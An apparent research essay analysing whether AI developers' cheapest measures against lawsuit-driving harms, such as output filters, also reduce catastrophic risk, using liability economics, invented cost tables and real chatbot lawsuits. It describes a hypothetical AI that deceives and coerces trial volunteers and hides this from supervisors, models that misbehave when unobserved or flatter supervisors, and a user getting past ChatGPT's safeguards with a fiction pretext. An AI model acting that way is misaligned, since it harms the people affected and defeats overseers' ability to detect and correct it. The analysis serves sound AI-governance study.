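# Whether the cheapest measures against compensable AI harms also reduce uninsurable catastrophic risk

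## Harms that courts can compensate and risks too large to insure

Liability law makes people and companies, including developers of artificial intelligence, pay for the harm they cause to others. In the United States, the first lawsuits over chatbots have reached the courts. Liability also helps prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to avoid causing it. That reason weakens as the possible harm grows, because no company can pay out more than its assets and insurance, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court to order payment. Many AI researchers, and the heads of several leading AI companies, think advanced systems could cause harm on that scale. So it matters whether the steps developers take to avoid ordinary lawsuits also make a catastrophe less likely.

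Suppose a family sues a chatbot company, alleging that its chatbot encouraged their son to harm himself. The company settles and adds a filter, a second program that reads each conversation and cuts it off when the talk turns to self-harm. Similar suits become less likely, but the case alone doesn't show whether a disaster does too. The filter doesn't stop a user who wants help making a pathogen, and it doesn't correct misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. However, the engineers who built the filter may have learned to monitor the model better, and the company may now employ a safety team that also looks into other dangers.

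The case is invented, but real suits resemble it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* among the first major batch of injury suits over general-purpose AI models. He adds that the legislatures now writing liability rules for AI developers are mostly thinking of the kinds of harm these models have allegedly already caused, such as suicides.

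### How damages are supposed to produce precaution

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to persons or property. Tort law provides remedies for such harm. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, though legislatures can override them. According to the primer, tort law is meant to compensate the injured, deter harmful conduct and punish wrongdoers. Deterrence matters most for a catastrophe, because compensation and punishment come too late.

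Negligence is the most common basis for a tort claim. The injured person (the plaintiff) must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. A driver who kills someone while looking at a phone has probably been negligent. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them was direct enough. The second requirement usually limits defendants' liability to injuries they could reasonably have anticipated.

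Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting rock with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Anyone who does either must pay for the resulting injuries, even after taking every reasonable precaution, because the law treats the activity itself as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the training and deployment of frontier AI systems the same way. Current law gives plaintiffs less, but Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung point out in Lawfare that developers already have considerable exposure, because they owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their work foreseeably endangers. Weil replies that the negligence test is too narrow. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or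 drunk, but never whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. He expects courts to be equally unwilling to ask whether a company should have released a poorly understood model at all.

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages for the harm suffered. In the primer's example, a defendant who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to property may owe the owner $3,000. US courts add punitive damages only for egregious behaviour, which in practice means malice or recklessness.

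Damages deter harm by giving a company a financial reason to prevent it when prevention costs less than the damages it expects to owe. Suppose a company sees a 1 in 10 chance that a known fault in its product will lead to a $10 million judgment. Its expected damages (the amount it would owe multiplied by the chance of owing it) are $1 million. If a repair costing $200,000 removes the fault, the company saves money by making the repair. If the repair costs $3 million, the company does better to leave the fault alone and pay any judgment. As long as the judgment equals the harm, the $3 million repair would also cost society more than it saved. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality when a product's price does not reflect it. Damages make the company bear the cost of that harm, so it weighs the harm as it weighs its own losses.

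Weil (2024) notes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that companies respond to the liability they expect, so a clear rule could change their conduct before any court awards damages. A legislature also does not have to know which precautions are the right ones. Weil considers this a great advantage because, on his account, nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe and developers know more than any regulator.

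A developer that is free to choose its own precautions, and wants to spend as little as possible, will start with the cheapest measure, meaning the one that removes the most expected compensable harm per dollar. It will not count harm for which no court could ever collect damages. The threat of lawsuits may also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, according to Ramakrishnan.

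### Where compensation stops

Compensable harm is small and traceable enough that a court can award damages and the defendant or its insurer can pay them. Weil calls this "practically compensable" harm. Uninsurable risk is the chance of harm so large that no plaintiff could collect, either because the money runs out or because the courts no longer function. This definition is much broader than the one insurance companies use. It includes both human extinction and a disaster that bankrupts everyone liable for it.

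The boundary between compensable harms and uninsurable risks is not fixed. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, Weil said that insurance policies currently tend to top out at around $10 billion. The host, Daniel Filan, noted that this would cover about 1,000 deaths, since US regulators value a statistical life at roughly $10 million. Weil nevertheless sets the threshold at $1 trillion in his paper, a hundred times higher. He called the true figure an open question and suggested starting from the low end and letting companies prove that they can do better. A developer that bought a $100 billion policy, for example, would move its own cutoff to $100 billion. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), the independent researcher Cristian Trout doubts that a liability cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and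 expects it only to make them do less.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. An AI-caused disaster as costly as Katrina would be uninsurable if the threshold were $10 billion but compensable if it were $1 trillion. One as costly as the pandemic would be uninsurable at either threshold.

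A claim can fail for reasons other than the size of the harm, even when the harm is modest and the defendant is rich. The available remedies depend on what went wrong.

The most familiar obstacle is that a defendant may be judgment-proof, meaning that its assets and insurance fall short of the damages it would owe. Friedman notes that victims then go without part of their compensation, and that the company has too little reason to take care because its liability is in effect capped at what it can pay. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so further deaths would make no difference to the company's finances. Compulsory insurance would ease this problem by making more money available for damages, as would Friedman's own scheme, under which the rest of the industry pays whatever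 the responsible firm cannot.

Courts cannot award compensation after human extinction, and Weil thinks that catastrophes well short of it could also leave the legal system unable to function. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem". Governments have often acted as insurers of last resort for risks such as terrorism and nuclear accidents, and they have a financial interest in preventing disasters they would have to pay for. Trout notes that this interest does not extend to existential risks, since a government could not pay for those either.

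Other harms are too diffuse to trace. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, mentions misinformation and election interference, which are unlikely to give any one person a legal claim. He also describes a chain of events more relevant to catastrophe. One developer publishes details of its model, lagging rivals catch up, the leaders hurry and take less care, and eventually one of the leaders releases a system that hurts people. The first developer raised the danger, but no court would hold it responsible, even if it could pay damages and the courts were working normally. Climate change is the standard example of this kind of harm. Weil's argument for liability depends on AI being mostly different, because he expects a particular system to injure particular people who will know whom to sue, and higher damages will not help where that expectation is wrong.

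Insolvency alone can badly distort a developer's choices. Suppose a firm can pay at most $50 billion from its assets and insurance, and its new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, equivalent to about a million deaths at $10 million a life. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm's expected payment is $5 million, or 0.5 per cent of the expected harm.

A precaution that would halve this firm's chance of causing the disaster is worth $500 million to the public but only $2.5 million to the firm. If it costs $3 million, a firm that looks only at its expected damages will turn it down. Doubling the size of the catastrophe to $20 trillion would not change that decision, because the firm's payment would still stop at $50 billion. An ordinary fault with a 1 in 20 chance of doing $100 million of harm also costs the firm $5 million in expected damages. The firm therefore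 has the same expected damages from both dangers, although the catastrophe carries 200 times the expected harm. If a simple filter can remove the ordinary fault for $100,000, the firm will buy that first.

These sums leave out that executives do not want to die in a catastrophe and that most would presumably hate to cause one. Weil grants this in the AXRP interview but argues that the end of the world would still be orders of magnitude less bad for a company than for everyone combined. A 50% chance of making $100 billion can look worth a one in a million chance of destroying the world to a company, even though the bet looks terrible to everyone else.

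### Weil's proposal and what it assumes

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk while they can still pay. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe (a near miss), the court would add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

He set this out in a January 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which starts from the claim that most of the expected harm from AI would come from scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. The proposal is still current. According to Ramakrishnan, a version titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* will appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, and a Harvard College (2026) notice for a February 2026 talk describes the same combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages.

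The plan assumes that engineering measures that prevent the small harm also tend to prevent the large one. Weil comes close to stating this in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. He would reserve punitive damages for cases in which a company's efforts against the smaller harm "would, by default, tend to mitigate the uninsurable risks", and his formula for the award includes a term, the elasticity, for how strongly they do so. This is more careful than assuming that every safety measure reduces every risk, but it still requires that such cases be reasonably common and that courts can recognise them. Trout doubts that such cases will be easy to find.

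Weil's own example shows how much depends on the developer's response. An AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Some participants fall ill and sue. Weil considers this a near miss, because a system that had hidden its misalignment until it could pursue larger aims might have done far more damage. To avoid a second lawsuit, the company could find out why the system deceives people and train that tendency out of it, which ought to lower the risk of both compensable harm and catastrophe. Or it could have a nurse phone each volunteer to confirm consent. The calls would probably protect the next group of volunteers quite well at little cost, but the system would remain just as deceptive.

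Weil told AXRP that he worries about companies that "iron out" the compensable cases without solving the catastrophic risk. In his Lawfare essay, he wrote that his scheme could fail if the most cost-effective measures against compensable harm did not proportionately reduce uninsurable risk. He saw no strong reason to expect this, but he gave no evidence either way.

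## When a precaution against small harms also lowers catastrophic risk

Weil's plan depends on how a developer responds to being sued. In the clinical-trial case, retraining the AI system would make a catastrophe less likely, but having a nurse phone the volunteers would not. Weil expresses this difference as a number, the elasticity of uninsurable risk.

### The elasticity

A precaution's elasticity is the percentage by which it cuts uninsurable risk divided by the percentage by which it cuts compensable harm. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives two hypothetical examples. If precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 50 ÷ 50, or 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2.

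A precaution with an elasticity of zero does not change the risk of catastrophe. If the elasticity is above 1, the precaution reduces that risk by a larger percentage than it reduces ordinary injuries. If the elasticity is negative, the precaution prevents ordinary injuries but makes catastrophe more likely.

The elasticity compares percentages, not dollar amounts. Suppose expected uninsurable harm is ten times as large as compensable harm. A precaution with an elasticity of 0.2 then prevents $2 of uninsurable harm for every $1 of compensable harm, so even a precaution with a fairly low elasticity can benefit the public a lot. The elasticity also depends slightly on the size of the reduction. If a company applied Weil's second precaution twice, with the same proportional effect each time, compensable harm would fall by 75% and uninsurable risk by 19%, which gives an elasticity of 0.25 instead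 of 0.2. Economists usually avoid this problem by defining elasticities for very small changes.

A more serious difficulty is that Weil writes of the elasticity with respect to a plaintiff's injury, but different measures can reduce the same injury. For the patients in the clinical trial, the elasticity is close to zero if the company hires the nurse and much higher if it retrains the system. Weil therefore needs a rule for choosing the measure. In a comment on his 2024 post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he chose the most cost-effective measure that the company could have taken to reduce the compensable harm further. This rule excludes measures already taken, so if the company has taken the cheapest one, the rule selects the next, which may reduce catastrophic risk much more.

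### Shared causes and shared remedies

People who say that small AI harms and catastrophic risk are linked may mean any of three things.

They may mean that compensable harms and catastrophic risk are correlated. More capable models with more users probably injure more people, and they may also be more likely to cause a disaster. An insurer could use that correlation to decide which developers to worry about, but it wouldn't show that preventing the injuries prevents the disaster. A filter that blocks harmful replies reduces injuries without making the model less capable, and once every developer has installed one, the number of injuries may no longer be a good guide to the risk of disaster.

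They may mean that the two harms share a cause, as a tendency to deceive might cause both in the clinical trial. This is a stronger claim than correlation, but it still doesn't show that the cheapest precaution against the small harm reduces the catastrophic risk, because that precaution may leave the cause in place. If a leaking roof stains the ceiling and rots the beams, the cheapest way to deal with the stain is to paint over it, which doesn't stop the beams from rotting.

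Or they may mean that the cheapest measure against the small harm also reduces the risk of the large one. Only this last claim lets us predict what a developer trying to save money on lawsuits will do about catastrophic risk. It can be true even if the harms have different causes. For example, an extra month of testing before release might reveal both that a model encourages self-harm and that it will explain how to make a pathogen, though these faults may have largely separate causes.

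The condition Weil sets for punitive damages is close to the third claim, although he writes of compensable harms that are correlated with uninsurable risks, which sounds like the first. A test of his proposal should use that condition. Evidence that everyday failures and dangerous ones come from the same flaw in a model would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show whether a developer has a cheaper way to stop the everyday failures than fixing that flaw.

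### How a cheap filter can displace better training

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the mechanism. A developer's models cause an average of $100 million of compensable harm a year. They also carry a small chance of catastrophe, which adds $1 billion a year in expected harm for which no court could collect damages. The developer pays only for the compensable harm, and it wants to minimize the total of its damages and safety spending. It can choose among three measures.

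| Measure | Yearly cost | Cut in compensable harm | Cut in uninsurable harm | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | $5m | 50% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Better alignment training | $30m | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Containment and security | $40m | 2% | 30% | 15 |

The filter blocks harmful replies after the model has written them. Alignment training reduces the model's tendency to do harm. Containment and security keep the model on its intended computers and prevent thieves from copying it. Each measure removes its percentage of the harm the others leave, so the filter and the training together cut compensable harm by 75%.

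In the first case, nobody has invented the filter. Alignment training costs $30 million and saves $50 million in damages, so the developer buys it. As a side effect, uninsurable harm falls from $1,000 million to $750 million. Compensatory damages alone have produced the outcome Weil would hope for.

Now suppose the filter becomes available. It costs $5 million and saves the same $50 million in damages. With the filter running, the training would cost $30 million and save only $25 million, half of the remaining compensable harm. The developer therefore buys the filter and skips the training, so uninsurable harm stays at $990 million.

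| Measures bought | Safety spending | Compensable harm left | Developer's total cost | Uninsurable harm left | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100m | $100m | $1,000m | $1,100m |
| Filter | $5m | $50m | $55m | $990m | $1,045m |
| Training | $30m | $50m | $80m | $750m | $830m |
| Containment | $40m | $98m | $138m | $700m | $838m |
| Filter and training | $35m | $25m | $60m | $742.5m | $802.5m |
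| All three | $75m | $24.5m | $99.5m | $519.8m | $619.3m |

Choosing the filter instead of the training saves the developer $25 million a year but leaves society as a whole $215 million worse off. The loss comes entirely from forgoing the training. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy the filter along with the other two measures.

The developer never buys containment, because it would cost $40 million and save at most $2 million in damages. Containment has by far the highest elasticity of the three precautions because it does almost nothing about compensable harm, which is also why the developer has no use for it. Averaging the elasticity of all available precautions would therefore be a mistake, since only the ones a developer would buy have any effect.

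This result depends on the assumed numbers. If compensable harm were above $120 million a year instead of $100 million, the training would pay for itself even with the filter in place, and the developer would buy both. The developer would also buy both if the filter stopped less than 40% of compensable harm, so in this range a less effective filter leads to a safer outcome. Containment would be worth buying only if compensable harm exceeded $8 billion a year.

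Whether the developer buys both measures also depends on how many of the same injuries they prevent. If the filter and the training prevented entirely different injuries, each would save $50 million and the developer would buy both. If they prevented exactly the same injuries, the training would save nothing once the filter was running. A cheap measure displaces a useful one only when it prevents so many of the same injuries that the useful one would no longer save more than it costs.

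Weil's word "further" matters here. The filter has an elasticity of only 0.02, but a developer that already has it and wants to reduce compensable harm further would turn to the training, which has an elasticity of 0.5. The developer stops just short of the training, which is the measure the public most needs it to take next, and a modest addition to its expected damages, such as Weil's punitive damages, might be enough to make the developer adopt it.

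### The economics of precautions with several effects

Economists have studied most parts of this problem, with car accidents and nuclear plants in mind. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed an injurer who can spend x on care, leaving a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The public wants the injurer to minimise x + p(x)h. However, an injurer with assets y smaller than h can lose only y, so if it cares only about its average costs, it will minimise x + p(x)y. Care saves the injurer less than it saves the public, so the injurer takes too little, or none if its assets are small enough.

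The same limit leads injurers to take up dangerous activities too often. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because it cannot lose more than the $100 million. This suggests that a judgment-proof AI developer will be too quick to build and release a dangerous model, and too careless in how it does so.

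This model has only one kind of care, so the only mistake a judgment-proof injurer makes in it is to take too little. The developer in the invented example chose the wrong kind of precaution, and explaining that choice requires a model in which precautions differ.

In *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (2003), Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Gerrit de Geest point out that some precautions make an accident less likely, while others make it less harmful. A pilot's care makes a crash less likely but no less harmful. A motorist who slows down reduces both the chance of hitting someone and the severity of the injury. A shipowner can take the two kinds of precaution separately, by buying navigation equipment to prevent a wreck and lifeboats to save the people on board if there is one.

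A judgment-proof shipowner has no financial reason to buy lifeboats. If a wreck would cost more than it owns, it loses everything whether ten people drown or a hundred. It does have a reason to buy navigation equipment, because avoiding the wreck also saves its assets. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) gives a numerical example in which an injurer has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident. If carelessness raises the harm from 120 to 240, the expected harm doubles from 12 to 24 but the injurer's expected payment stays at 10. If carelessness instead doubles the chance of an accident to 20% and the harm stays at 120, the expected harm again rises from 12 to 24, but the expected payment rises from 10 to 20, so the injurer bears most of the increase.

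An injurer may even choose to be judgment-proof. Suppose a shipowner has $120 million and a 10% chance of a wreck that would do $240 million of harm, and that $5 million of lifeboats would reduce this harm to $80 million. With the lifeboats, the owner could pay for the wreck in full, and its expected cost would be $5 million plus $8 million, or $13 million. Without them, it could lose no more than its $120 million, so its expected cost would be $12 million. The owner saves $1 million by leaving the lifeboats behind, even though they would prevent $16 million of expected harm. Under the formula in Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's first paper, this owner would buy the lifeboats only if it had assets of at least $130 million.

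In some cases the owner then buys more navigation equipment than it would have with lifeboats on board, because each wreck now costs it more. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest call this a substitution effect, and it resembles what the filter did to alignment training. It occurs only if the owner's assets exceed the harm that a wreck would do with proper lifeboats. So a developer that neglects emergency measures won't make up for it with extra care to avoid accidents if a catastrophe would bankrupt it however well it had prepared. It will spend too little on both.

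In AI, the equivalent of lifeboats is any measure that limits how far a failure can spread, such as containment, a reliable way to shut a system down, or a limit on how many copies run at once. These measures do little about a chatbot that gives one person bad advice, but they could limit the damage from a misaligned system to one company instead of a whole economy. If the disaster would bankrupt the developer with or without them, the developer has as little reason to pay for them as the shipowner has to buy lifeboats.

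The distinction also suggests that a precaution should have a high elasticity if it stops a model from developing a tendency that causes both small and large harms. One that intervenes just before the small injury occurs, as the filter and the nurse do, should have an elasticity close to zero.

Shavell finds that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful defendant owes nothing under negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find the same and conclude that their results strengthen the case for the "good old negligence rule". This is in tension with Weil's support for strict liability for frontier AI.

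In the invented example, suppose a court decided that reasonable care meant having both the filter and the alignment training. The developer would buy both, because they would cost $35 million and it would owe no damages, while buying only the filter would cost it $55 million, including damages. However, a court that counted only compensable harm would never set this standard, because the training costs $30 million and prevents only $25 million of such harm once the filter is in place. The court would have to count harm for which nobody could sue. It would also have to stop short of requiring containment, because compliance would then cost $75 million and the developer would buy only the filter and pay the damages.

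So far the developer could buy as much of each measure as it liked, but the people who can make AI systems safer have limited time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain what happens when an employer rewards only part of a job. In their example, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may work harder on the basic skills in the test but spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the test leaves out. In their model, an employer that can't measure an essential part of the work may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if it could measure the other part perfectly.

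This result assumes that people do some useful work without a bonus because they enjoy it or care about it. That assumption fits AI developers fairly well, since many safety researchers took their jobs because they worry about catastrophe. If their employer starts losing lawsuits over chatbots, it may move them to problems that lead to lawsuits. Liability for small harms could then make catastrophe more likely, even though every measure the company adopted was harmless in itself.

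But the outcome depends on how the two kinds of work affect each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom call two tasks substitutes if doing more of one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. In their formula for the best bonus, the employer should reward the measurable task less if the tasks are substitutes and more if they are complements. Two projects that need the same engineers in the same week are substitutes. They are complements if, for example, a tool for reading a model's internal reasoning helps with both, because building it for one project leaves less work for the other. A company can also hire more engineers, which a single teacher cannot do, though this helps less if qualified people are scarce.

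### Internal use, slower release and remedies that backfire

Some of a developer's most important choices don't look like safety measures. For example, a developer that keeps a model for its own staff has almost no customers who could sue. The effect on uninsurable risk depends on where that risk comes from. Suppose half of it comes from outside users, such as a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen, and the other half from theft of the model or from misalignment while the model works inside the company. If internal use removes 95% of compensable harm and 95% of the risk from outside users, total uninsurable risk falls by 47.5%, half as much as compensable harm, so the elasticity is 0.5. In this simple case, the elasticity equals the share of uninsurable risk that comes from outside users. Someone who worries mainly about misuse should therefore expect a higher elasticity than someone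 who worries mainly about misalignment.

Another drawback of internal use is that when a model used only by employees goes wrong in small ways, the company may be the only one to find out, and no injured outsider will sue. This matters because, as Weil wrote in his essay for the think tank LawAI, liability works poorly against uninsurable risks if warning shots are unlikely.

Slower deployment looks more promising. If a developer serves half as many people, it should cause roughly half as many injuries, and the chance that one of its users is a terrorist falls too. For this kind of misuse, the elasticity could be close to 1. However, halving the number of users does not halve the risk from a misaligned model, since a single copy could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Delay reduces that risk only if the developer uses the time to find and correct the fault, and it may achieve even less if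 a less careful competitor takes over the customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), by Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, describes an existential race for market share among frontier developers and argues that it unbalances their research spending.

The cost of delay is a greater obstacle. If a new model would earn $10 million a day and the developer loses those earnings for good, a five-day delay would cost $50 million. The developer in the example could save that much in a year by halving its compensable harm, but the filter would also halve the harm, for a tenth of the price. So slowing down may well have a high elasticity, but a developer that thinks only about lawsuits is unlikely to choose it first. It might slow down if no filter worked and the expected damages were large compared with its profits.

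A developer may also delay a model's public release while its own staff keep using it. People outside the company would see this as a slower release, but its effect on uninsurable risk would depend on that internal use.

Other remedies could reduce ordinary harm but make catastrophe more likely. If patients sue because a medical chatbot gives them the wrong doses, the developer's simplest solution might be a larger, more capable model that makes fewer mistakes. That model could also be better at helping to design a pathogen or deceiving the people who supervise it. Or the developer might have one AI system check the work of thousands of others because it catches more errors than tired human reviewers. Patients would receive safer advice, but a single flaw in the checker could affect every system at once. Training a model whenever it visibly misbehaves could also teach it to misbehave where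 nobody is looking. Researchers have tested this possibility in experiments.

Even a filter that does no harm itself can increase uninsurable harm if it encourages the developer to expand. The filter in the example halves the damages the developer expects to pay for each user, so serving more users becomes more profitable. It also cuts uninsurable harm by 1%. If that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, an increase of just over 1% in users cancels that reduction. A 10% increase would raise uninsurable harm to $1,089 million, compared with $1,000 million before the developer bought the filter. With the training, the developer could serve a third more users before uninsurable harm returned to $1,000 million.

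### How high the elasticity is likely to be

The argument for a high elasticity is that a developer cannot know in advance who will sue it. It can write a filter for self-harm after a suicide, but the next case may involve medical advice, fraud or something nobody has thought of. The cost of building and maintaining a separate filter for each adds up, and in the example the developer would prefer alignment training once filters that do the same job cost more than $30 million in total. Strict liability strengthens this argument, because a developer would have to pay even for injuries it could not reasonably have expected, and a more careful model is the only protection against faults that nobody has listed.

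Lawsuits can also make a company more cautious in general. Its directors may ask for more evidence before a release, and its lawyers may ask what else the model could do. The company may hire a safety team to deal with the first cases. Much of the team's cost comes at the start, when it builds its tests and monitoring tools. Once it has those, looking for more dangerous behaviour costs less. This is the complementary case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and it could make the elasticity of a whole safety programme much higher than that of any filter the programme produces.

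I would expect this effect to be real but easy to exaggerate.

A safety team that exists because of lawsuits will probably spend most of its time on whatever is likely to cause the next one. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the remaining tasks to another, so that rewards for the first kind do not draw effort away from the second. On this view, a developer should have separate people working on catastrophic risk, but liability for ordinary injuries gives it no reason to pay them.

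The case for a low elasticity also rests on how ordinary injuries happen. Developers can prevent many of them cheaply, for example by filtering a chatbot's replies before it sends them. The developer learns what went wrong from the complaint and can check within weeks whether the filter has helped. Customers care about these injuries too. Trout observes that market forces complement liability for product accidents and small risks, so developers already have a second reason to deal with them, while market pressure is much weaker for catastrophic accidents that mainly hurt outsiders.

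According to Trout, developers tend to underinvest in safety research because much of the cost comes upfront and competitors share the benefits. A filter for one company's chatbot is less useful to its rivals, which gives the developer a further reason to choose it over alignment research.

For chatbots, then, the first measures that developers buy probably have a low elasticity. A higher elasticity is more plausible for AI systems that act on their own. A nurse can phone the volunteers in one clinical trial, but a company that has people confirm every action of a system handling millions of tasks will lose most of what it hoped to gain from automation. Making the system trustworthy may then be cheaper. Developers could also have a reason to pay for containment, because a company can sue if such a system damages its computers.

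## What lawsuits and incidents have led AI companies to change

By late 2026, AI companies had faced enough lawsuits to give some idea of which precautions they take in response. The companies rarely publish what a precaution costs or how much harm it prevents, so outsiders have to infer which measures are cheapest from which ones a company took first and how much work each seems to involve.

Most of the lawsuits concern books that companies copied or things that chatbots wrote. A different kind of harm appeared in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

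### Copyright

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has agreed to the largest copyright settlement in US history. Authors sued it in 2024 for downloading their books from pirate libraries. In July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion payment, or about $3,000 for each eligible work, according to *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). About 350 authors opted out, and several are suing separately.

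Another judge, William Alsup, had already decided the more important legal question in June 2025. He ruled that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use, an exception that lets people use protected work without permission, but that keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, which Alsup allowed. Thubron reports in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* that the settlement requires the company to destroy the pirated files.

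The cheapest way to avoid claims over pirated books is to buy the books. At $20 a copy, the roughly 500,000 works in Anthropic's settlement would have cost $10 million, less than 1% of what the company is paying. But a model learns the same things from a bought book as from a pirated one, so this precaution doesn't reduce catastrophic risk.

The potential damages didn't depend much on the harm either. They could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars if the case had gone to trial, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. US copyright law lets courts award damages within a set range for each work without proof of what the owner lost, so a developer can face a ruinous judgment over a fairly modest injury. That threat will make it careful about where it gets its books.

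Copyright claims also encourage developers to block replies that reproduce protected text. The family in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, alleges that OpenAI already used such technology against users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If so, OpenAI may have built its filter where it expected to be sued, or a request for song lyrics may be easier to recognise than a user in distress.

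### Suicide, delusions and violence

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a role-playing chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company later barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters and agreed to settle the case. The age limit keeps a vulnerable group away from the product, but adults still talk to the same model.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. Orlins, in *Objection*, a newsletter that openly takes the family's side, reports from their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the conversations continued. By this account, OpenAI had already built the difficult part of a filter, which is recognising dangerous messages, and only needed to make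 the chatbot act on the warnings. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he had got round its safeguards by saying he was "building a character" for a story.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said in a blog post that it planned to improve its safeguards, including by refining how it blocked content and making emergency services easier to reach. It has since said that it added more protections for children to ChatGPT. Like the filter in the invented example, these measures leave the model's general behaviour largely unchanged.

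Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to Orlins, four were about suicides and three were about delusions that ended in psychiatric hospital care. Delusions are harder to filter than plans for self-harm, because one message may be enough to reveal such a plan, but a delusion can grow over weeks of conversation in which no single reply looks dangerous.

Of the chatbot claims so far, those about delusions give a developer the best reason to change the model itself. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A developer could respond cheaply by limiting how long a conversation lasts, or it could train the model to disagree with users when they are wrong. The training might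 also reduce catastrophic risk if the tendency that leads a model to flatter users also leads it to tell its supervisors what they want to hear.

The courts are a long way from deciding whether ChatGPT's design was at fault. In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco coordinated 12 of the California cases and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Six months later the trial judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A federal judge let the Soelberg estate's suit go ahead in April, but he ruled only that it did not duplicate a suit over the mother's death. OpenAI therefore changed ChatGPT well before any verdict, as Weil would expect of a company that responds to the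 liability it foresees.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. The states used the same lawyers, and their complaints shared long identical passages. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

The states allege under consumer-protection law that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). OpenAI could address the marketing complaint by changing its advertisements, so only the design complaint gives it a reason to change the product.

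Another group of claims concerns violence against others. After a school shooting in Canada in February 2026, surviving teachers, staff and students alleged that ChatGPT had helped and encouraged the attacker to plan it. *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) counted 30 new suits on one day in September. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

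The obvious precaution is to have software flag conversations about violence and staff decide when to call the police. This could also lower catastrophic risk, because a company that watches for people planning a shooting may notice someone planning a much larger attack. How much it helps depends on what the software flags. A person trying to make a pathogen may never mention violence and may seem to be an ordinary biology student. The monitoring also does nothing about a misaligned or stolen model.

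### Wrong advice and defamation

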